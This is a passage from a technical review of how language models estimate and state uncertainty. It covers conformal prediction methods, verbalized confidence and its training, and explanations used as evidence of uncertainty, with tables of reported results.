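APS had coverage of about 99% or more on every question set, but its prediction sets contained between 5.57 and 6 of the six options on average, so they were valid but ruled out too few options to be useful. This can happen when a model is often confidently wrong. If the correct option has a probability near zero on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold has to admit options with probabilities near zero, which on most questions includes nearly all of them.

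Rounding can make this worse. On questions about dialogue, a score of 1 − p produced sets averaging 5.72 options, while −ln p produced sets averaging 3.38. Both scores rank the options in the same order, so with exact arithmetic they would give the same sets. The likely explanation is that 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 when p is tiny, so many options tie at the threshold.

### Averaging over rewordings

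A set can also change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Xin and colleagues designed a score to reduce this effect. Like SPUQ, their method uses several paraphrases of a question, but it scores each option separately.

Qwen3-8B first writes six paraphrases. The model under test reads each one with the answer options, and the program takes the final-layer hidden state of the last token. A small network, called a proxy, converts this hidden state into a probability for each option. The proxy is trained on labelled questions that are not in the calibration set. The score for option y is the average over the paraphrases x′₁, …, x′₆:

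S(x, y) = (1/6) Σ (1 − p(y | x′ᵢ)).

One variant gives more weight to paraphrases whose hidden states are close to that of the original question, and another uses the highest of the six scores. If an option has a probability of 0.9 under five paraphrases and 0.3 under the sixth, its average score is 0.2 and its highest is 0.7. Using the highest score makes the sets about 5–15% larger.

Xin and colleagues tested the score in three settings. The normal setting uses the original questions. In the fully reworded setting, a language model rewords all the questions, including those for training and calibration. In the semi-reworded setting, it rewords only the test questions, as might happen if users phrase their questions differently from the calibration examples. The table gives coverage and average set size for the averaged score. The last column shows −ln p from a single wording, without a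 proxy.

| Questions | Normal | Fully reworded | Semi-reworded | Semi-reworded, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.9%, 2.05 | 89.9%, 2.19 | 92.1%, 2.26 | 90.1%, 2.55 |
| Reading comprehension | 91.3%, 1.25 | 91.5%, 1.25 | 92.2%, 1.31 | 88.6%, 1.62 |
| Commonsense | 90.5%, 1.44 | 90.2%, 1.37 | 93.2%, 1.56 | 89.2%, 1.69 |
| Dialogue | 92.7%, 1.55 | 90.4%, 1.36 | 95.9%, 1.70 | 91.4%, 3.36 |
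| Summaries | 95.1%, 1.00 | 90.5%, 1.08 | 94.2%, 1.00 | 88.7%, 2.66 |

The difference was clearer on US medical exam questions. Rewording the test questions lowered coverage from 90.5% to 85.0% with −ln p, but only from 91.7% to 90.8% with the paraphrase-aware score, which also produced smaller prediction sets.

Most of the reduction in set size comes from the proxy. In a separate comparison in the semi-reworded setting, prediction sets averaged 2.89 options across the five general question sets with raw probabilities, 1.37 with a proxy and a single wording, and 1.33 with the full method. The paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable. With the same proxy, averaging over six wordings reduced the number of options that entered or left a set after rewording from 0.20 to 0.17 per question. Without a proxy, averaging raw probabilities increased it from 0.36 to 0.58.

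In the semi-reworded setting, the guarantee also assumes that paraphrases of a reworded question have the same distribution as paraphrases of the original. If the two distributions differ by an average distance of ε, Xin and colleagues prove that coverage with m paraphrases changes by at most mε. With six paraphrases and a distance of 0.05, guaranteed coverage would fall from 90% to 60%. In another test, coverage on reworded MMLU questions averaged 85.5% over three runs, compared with 92.1% in the table. Generating the paraphrases also makes the method 23 to 83 times slower than running the model once.

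### Sampling until the set is large enough

Free text has too many possible answers to score them all, so a program has to work with the answers it samples. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to calibrate the sampling. The model generates one answer at a time, and the program rejects an answer if its probability is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. The program stops after 20 samples, or earlier if the set looks good enough, for example when the most probable answer passes a threshold.

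This procedure has three thresholds, which can't be set by sorting one list of scores, so the program tries many combinations on the labelled questions. For each combination, it counts the failures, meaning questions whose set contains no acceptable answer. It keeps a combination only if so few failures would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above the target. For a target of 10% and a single combination tested on 100 questions, four failures would pass a test at the 5% level, but five would not. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard. From the combinations that pass, the program chooses one that keeps the sets small and wastes few samples.

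The guarantee is therefore that, with 95% probability over the choice of labelled questions, at least 90% of future sets will contain an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the answers' probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those made by drawing a fixed number of samples.

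Calibration can't put an answer in the set if the model never generates it. If the model is equally likely to give any of ten birth years for the painter, and one of them is correct, 20 samples will miss the correct year 12% of the time, so a 10% error rate can't be achieved for such questions. Coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which some sampled answer matches the reference, a limit that *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the "matchability ceiling". *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee only for error rates above a minimum level.

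### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method returns a single answer, made less specific until it is likely to be entirely correct. A vaguer statement works like a larger set of answers, since "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born anywhere in the state.

In their version, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. The program scores each claim by how many of five further answers support it, then deletes low-scoring claims. To calibrate the cutoff, people label the claims in a set of answers as true or false. Suppose an answer has true claims with scores of 5 and 2 and a false claim with a score of 4. The cutoff has to be above 4 to remove the false claim, so the true claim with a score of 2 is removed too. Each labelled answer gives one cutoff. With 99 labelled answers, using the 90th smallest cutoff guarantees that at least 90% of new answers will contain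 no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80% after the method removed around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points after the method removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount after the method removed about a tenth. Because so few answers were labelled, the results varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

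If ten of the 99 labelled answers contained a misconception that all five further answers repeated, the 90th smallest cutoff would be above 5, and the program would delete every claim from every answer, leaving users with no information. The guarantee would still hold, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct.

The method also scores each claim independently, so in a chain of reasoning it can delete a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model samples its output, rather than filtering finished text.

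### Groups hidden by the average

Overall coverage of 90% can hide poor results for some users. If coverage is 95% on 900 questions about common diseases and 45% on 100 questions about rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured coverage by medical specialty, building each set from 20 sampled responses. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on biomedical text, reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Each specialty had at most 145 questions, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target overall, with 85.5% coverage and an average of 1.08 options per set. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions. Sampling only 20 answers may also have contributed, since 20 identical wrong answers don't indicate which other option is correct.

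No method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of question from a finite sample without assumptions about the data, but a program can adjust its threshold to the type of question. Xin and colleagues tried this by grouping questions with similar meanings. With 20 groups of MMLU questions in the semi-reworded setting, their score's coverage still differed from the 90% target by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for 1 − p. Some of this deviation comes from the small number of questions in each group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that also adapts to the prompt. The method keeps the guarantee of average coverage, and the paper reports more stable coverage on long answers and multiple-choice questions.

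### Changes after calibration

Exchangeability fails if a system calibrated on trivia then answers medical questions. It can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights. With thresholds calibrated under those same settings, coverage averaged 90.2%. With thresholds from the other eleven settings, it averaged 63.9%, and the worst choice of threshold gave 50.8%.

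Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can cut a correct option's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, and a threshold of 0.08 then excludes it.

For claim removal with retrieved documents, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists further changes that can break exchangeability, including rephrasing the query and using a different model to write the answer or split it into claims.

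If the possible settings are known in advance, one remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each and use the largest. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, this restored the target coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. The effect of a mismatch varied too much between models and datasets to predict. On one dataset of commands for mobile devices, average coverage stayed within a few percentage points of the target even without the correction.

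## Confidence stated by the model

Conformal prediction needs labelled questions, and many uncertainty scores need repeated sampling or access to the network. A user with only a chat window can still ask the model how sure it is. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence, but they use the term for three different things: a number the model writes, a phrase such as "very likely", and P(True), a probability that a program reads from the network.

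### Numbers, phrases and P(True)

A program can get a model's stated confidence by adding a request for it to the question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct, "as a whole number from 0 to 100". The prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among four options, and the program divides the model's number by 100. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses two steps instead. The model first gives only its answer, and then a second prompt asks for the probability that this answer is correct. In both methods the number is generated text, not a token probability, so a model can write "60" with a token probability of 0.99.

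A phrase needs a table that converts it into a number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built one from studies in psychology and decision science that asked people what such phrases mean. It covers 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each, and gives "impossible" a value of 0 and "toss-up" a value of 0.5. For an answer that contains n phrases with values v₁, …, vₙ, the uncertainty score is

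1 − (1/n) Σ vᵢ.

An answer with both "likely" (0.655) and "almost certain" (0.92) scores 0.21.

For P(True), the program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and looks up the probabilities of the possible replies. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, use the replies "yes" and "no":

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the probability of other tokens is ignored. Yeom and colleagues also call this verbalized confidence, although the model doesn't have to write anything. P(True) is a white-box method because it needs token probabilities, whereas methods that have the model state its confidence as a number or phrase are black-box. P(True) also differs from the probability of the answer itself. "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" can have very different sequence probabilities,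 but both should have a high P(True) if the answer is correct.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes the early tests as encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers through P(True), and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a black-box model for its confidence could work better than token probabilities.

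In principle, a single request could replace ten samples: after guessing the painter's birth year, the imagined model could write "10" as its confidence. But a model that has learned the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would probably not write a low number for that answer, or reply "no" when asked whether it is correct. This may be why P(True) did much worse on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests.

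### Tests of stated numbers

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that models cannot train on them. A quarter involve spatial reasoning and another quarter precise arithmetic. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book or for a fact that the model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models on the benchmark three times each.

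The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
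| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. Its Brier score ties with that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so that score is weak evidence for the claim. The other columns support it better. Gemini has a higher calibration error than Opus or GPT-5 Standard, and it owes more of its good Brier score to being right often. Compared with a constant confidence, Gemini's stated numbers reduce the Brier score by 28%, while Opus's reduce it by 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite, a constant would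 have been better than the numbers they wrote.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. The human volunteer had internet access but only one minute per question, so the comparison with people is rough. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

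To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they designed LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the true probability for a guess k and a margin r:

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

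where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. The stated confidence can therefore be checked on each question, without grouping answers into bins.

When the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident with the narrow margin and underconfident with the wide one. Psychologists have found the same hard–easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

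The confidence stated by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. However, LifeEval is hard because lifespans are unpredictable, so it mainly tests how well a model states aleatoric uncertainty. A model could do well on it and still be overconfident about a birth year it has never seen.

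### Stated numbers against token probabilities

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared methods of estimating confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, confidence stated in phrases, and confidence stated in numbers. All the methods were better calibrated in English than in the other languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated numbers and token probabilities had about the same calibration error on exam questions in English, but in African languages the error was 0.561 for stated numbers and 0.429 for token probabilities.

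Stated numbers did better in other tests. In *Why Don't You Know?*, they ranked answers better than sequence probability did. Michael and colleagues found them slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, but the models in that study reasoned in writing before choosing an option. This pushes the option's token probability close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong, a problem that doesn't arise when the model answers immediately.

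### What "very likely" is worth

Duan and colleagues also estimated the confidence value of each phrase when a model uses it. Their method, VOCAL, adjusts the values in the table to best predict which answers are correct. To stabilize the values of rare phrases, it penalizes large differences between the values of similarly worded phrases. The table compares the human values with those fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions.

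| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

GPT-4o's answers containing "I think" were more likely to be correct than those containing "very likely", although people take "very likely" to express more confidence. A reader who gives "very likely" its usual meaning would trust the "very likely" answers too much.

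The exact values are less reliable than their order. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word, which is implausible. The values also come from one model on one dataset, where some phrases probably occurred only a few times. The prompt supplied a list of uncertainty phrases and worked examples, so the results may not show how GPT-4o expresses uncertainty without such a prompt. The values that people assign to these phrases are uncertain too. Terranova and colleagues argue that a single number for each phrase is not enough, because people's understanding of such phrases is vague and varies between languages.

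Fitted values still make confidence phrases more useful as an uncertainty score. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of 0.41 with human-derived values, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with fitted values. On harder arithmetic with DeepSeek-V3.1, VOCAL reached 0.715, compared with 0.567 for perplexity. Values fitted to one model's science answers gave AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on other models' answers, so models seem to use the phrases somewhat similarly.

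### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward that depends on the stated confidence p:

2p − p² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong.

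If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, the true probability that the answer is correct. When q is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. A simpler reward of p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one is not proper. Its expected value is p(2q − 1), so stating 1 would give the highest expected reward for any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

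Guo and colleagues' reward is equivalent to one point for a correct answer minus the squared error used in the Brier score. The point for correctness is needed because a model trained on the squared error alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. With the combined reward, the best expected reward for an answer with probability q of being right is q², which increases with q.

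Training with this reward reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating a confidence of 0.358 would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every answer. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

In a second experiment, they trained the model to write a marker during its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without it and earns 0 with it. If writing the marker doesn't affect the answer, it raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%. A system can use the marker to look up a fact before the model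 finishes its answer, whereas a confidence score given at the end comes too late for that.

P(True) can also improve with training. Yeom and colleagues trained models on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems, and also trained them to judge correct and incorrect solutions with "yes" or "no". For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.727 to 0.797. Training only on correct solutions lowered it to 0.710. For the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, their method raised the AUROC but also the calibration error.

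### When the starting numbers are too narrow

A proper reward favors well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only the numbers that a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even most of the wrong answers had high stated confidence.

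They show that this slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for that value, and J the average reward over all values. The gradient for the logit of cᵢ is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.3 with probability 0.02. If the reward is the negative squared error, the gradient towards 0.3 is about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. With ten samples, there is an 82% chance that 0.3 would never appear, and the samples would then provide no evidence that a lower number was better.

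When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the combined reward, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve during training. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, the narrow range of its initial confidence did not completely prevent learning, as its average AUROC over all eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after.

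Their remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The program samples 50 answers to each question and gives every answer the target

c* = ½ (share of the 50 that are correct) + ½ z,

where z is 1 if this answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the true success rate. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the program draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

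Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved the average calibration error and AUROC for all five methods tested. With the combined reward, the calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions unlike the training data. An error of 0.182 is still high, so the learned calibration carries over only partly to new subjects.

### A failed attempt to teach agreement

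Sampling ten answers is slow, so Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one run the confidence that ten samples would indicate. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set each question's confidence target by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

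Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. Training lowered AUROC to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing "95" every time.

In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. But the model now almost always wrote "5" or "95". Answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those with 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Accuracy again fell by more than seven percentage points.

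The experiment shows that confidence training needs examples of low confidence, which fits Wang and colleagues' results. It doesn't show that a model can learn to state its own consistency without labels, because the training signal that Cacioli calls self-consistency counts correct answers and so requires reference answers, unlike a measure of agreement alone.

### An internal signal or an imitation of how people talk

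A model's stated confidence could reflect something the network computes about its answer, or it could be the kind of number people tend to write in that context. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence of an internal signal in Gemma 3 27B. They studied the hidden state at the line break right after an answer. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so this state cannot depend on the later request for confidence.

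When researchers replaced a model's internal state with the corresponding state from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. In another test, they blocked the model from attending to earlier text at the point where it states its confidence. Blocking attention to the line break after the answer changed the stated number in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model therefore seems to store a signal when it finishes the answer and retrieve it later.

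A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the stored hidden state explained 38%. But stated confidence doesn't necessarily predict correctness better. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer better than whether the answer was correct. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". When confidence was stated as a number, the AUROC for predicting this choice was typically 0.20 higher than the AUROC for predicting correctness, compared with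 a typical difference of 0.02 for token probabilities.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence measured only correctness, because a model might abstain whenever its confidence is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. So there is an internal signal, but it partly reflects whether the model will answer or abstain.

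Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a related pattern in two models with three billion parameters, where replacing a wrong answer with the correct one sometimes sharply lowered the model's stated confidence. They traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Adjusting ten of these cut the calibration error on questions about obscure subjects from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Lowering every confidence score towards the model's overall accuracy would also reduce this error, so the result does not by itself show that the models became better at detecting their mistakes.

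Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models have accurate information about their own errors but do not use it when stating confidence. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found one direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy and another that predicts stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them was below 0.04, so they were almost at right angles. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it appears, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles.

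A model's stated probabilities may sometimes need only to be rescaled. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a classifier trained on a forecasting model's hidden states ranked forecasts almost as well as the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. But the classifier's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. A table that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies might remove much of the difference in calibration error.

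Xia and colleagues tested whether models imitate expressions of confidence in their training data, using models whose training data is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents with wording similar to the question and answer, and ten with wording similar to the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated each document's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient for the full exchange, then compared every document in one group with every document in the other. The question-and-answer documents had more influence in 44% of these comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and in 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

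However, removing the stated number from the exchange hardly changed these results. Xia and colleagues consider this a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the measure depends mostly on the question, the answer and the wording of the request. It may therefore explain little about why the model wrote "0.9" instead of "0.6".

The stated numbers are better evidence that models imitate people, who tend to round probabilities. In LifeEval, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if every whole number were equally likely. For reasoning models, the figure was 61%. Yet the reasoning models' numbers closely followed the true probabilities, so a rounded number can still be informative about the chance of being right.

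## Explanations as evidence of uncertainty

A user who sees a stated confidence of 60% still has to guess what might be wrong with the answer. An explanation could be more useful, so researchers have studied the reasons models give for their answers. Some measure how uncertain the explanation is. Others use explanations to predict whether the answer is wrong, or have the model describe why it is uncertain. An explanation can have low uncertainty even when the answer is wrong, since a model may explain a wrong answer in the same way every time.

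### Confidence in an explanation

Tanneru and colleagues had InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers in two ways. In a word-importance explanation, the model lists the words in the question that mattered most to its answer. In a chain-of-thought explanation, it writes out its reasoning step by step. The questions came from five datasets, three of arithmetic word problems and two of commonsense questions, with 100 questions from each dataset.

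When the models also stated their confidence in these explanations, the average was 94.46% and most scores were close to 100%, so the scores can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

Tanneru and colleagues' alternative, which they call probing, generates several explanations and measures how well they agree with the original. One version paraphrases the question ten times. The other keeps the question fixed and samples five explanations at temperature 1. For word lists, agreement is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both lists. If "fewer, peaches, Steven" becomes "fewer, Steven, peaches", the agreement is only 1/3, even though the words are the same. For two chains of thought, it is

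agreement = (matched steps in both explanations) / (total steps in both explanations),

where a step counts as matched if an NLI classifier finds an equivalent step in the other explanation. Suppose one explanation has three steps, two of them matched, and the other has two steps, both matched. The agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

Tanneru and colleagues then compared agreement with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. For word lists, they replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms took the same places in the new list. For chains of thought, they cut off the reasoning after each step and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the later steps may have contributed nothing, which counts against faithfulness.

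With InstructGPT, datasets with more stable explanations generally had more faithful ones, although one of the five was an exception for chains of thought. Stated confidence varied too little to be useful in this way. The trend across five dataset averages doesn't show that a stable explanation of one answer is more faithful than an unstable one. For word lists, the measures of stability and faithfulness also overlap, because both test whether a ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

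The evidence that stable explanations indicate correct answers is weaker. Tanneru and colleagues ran 20 tests of whether the stability of chains of thought from GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT differed between right and wrong answers. Only four differences were statistically significant, all for InstructGPT on arithmetic.

### A guarantee for important words

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) adapts conformal prediction to word-importance explanations. The model scores the importance of each word in a question from 0 to 1, and the method keeps the words above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using questions in which people have marked the essential words. For new questions of the same kind, the kept words include on average at least a chosen share (1 − α) of the essential words.

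Li and Huai tested the method on medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, setting α to 0.45 and 0.8, so the guarantees covered only 55% and 20% of the marked words. With α at 0.45, Gemini's explanations on one dataset missed 44% of the marked words, just under the 45% limit. On another dataset, they kept about three words per question. A second version of the method allows for noisy questions by giving each word its highest score across possible synonym replacements.

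As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. It applies to the words that people consider essential, which may not be the words that influenced the model, so an explanation could have the same guarantee even if the model guessed the answer.

### Averaging over explanations

To estimate confidence in the answer itself, Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, start from the idea that people are confident in an answer when it has likely explanations and its rivals have none. Their method works on multiple-choice questions. The model writes N explanations, e₁, …, e_N, and estimates for each the probability ρₙ that it follows logically from the question. The program then puts each explanation back into the prompt and reads off the probabilities of the answer options. The confidence in answer a is

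p(a | q) = Σ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ.

Suppose three explanations have plausibilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the probabilities of an answer given each explanation are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain average of the answer's probabilities is 0.60, but the average weighted by plausibility is 0.81 because the explanation that makes the answer unlikely is implausible.

Becker and Soatto used five explanations per question and tested the method on commonsense, medicine, law and physics questions, and on TruthfulQA. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The consistency method samples five chains of thought and counts how often each answer occurs.

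| Method | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 calibration error | GPT-4 AUROC | GPT-4 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.144 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.797 | 0.144 |
| Consistency | 0.789 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.137 |
| Weighted explanations | 0.800 | 0.189 | 0.859 | 0.139 |

The method ranked answers better than the alternatives, especially with GPT-4, but was no better calibrated than simple counting. The plausibility weights seem to contribute little. In a separate comparison on GPT-3.5, adding them to a plain average of the answer probabilities raised the mean AUROC from 0.805 to 0.811.

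The most striking result is on TruthfulQA, where the method had an AUROC of 0.948 with GPT-4 and the best alternative had 0.849. Many of the methods in earlier sections do badly on common misconceptions. However, a multiple-choice question includes the true answer among its options, so the model can argue for it in some of the explanations. If someone asked the model which man-made structure is visible from the Moon without giving it options, it might argue for the Great Wall in all five explanations.

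Explanations for wrong answers can be hard to tell from explanations for right ones. When Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 justify both right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the average token log-probabilities of the two groups of explanations overlapped heavily. The model's own estimates of each explanation's plausibility worked better and identified some of the false explanations, but many still scored as well as true ones. Because the same model wrote and rated the explanations, its ratings can reflect the same misconceptions.

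### Signs of doubt in reasoning traces

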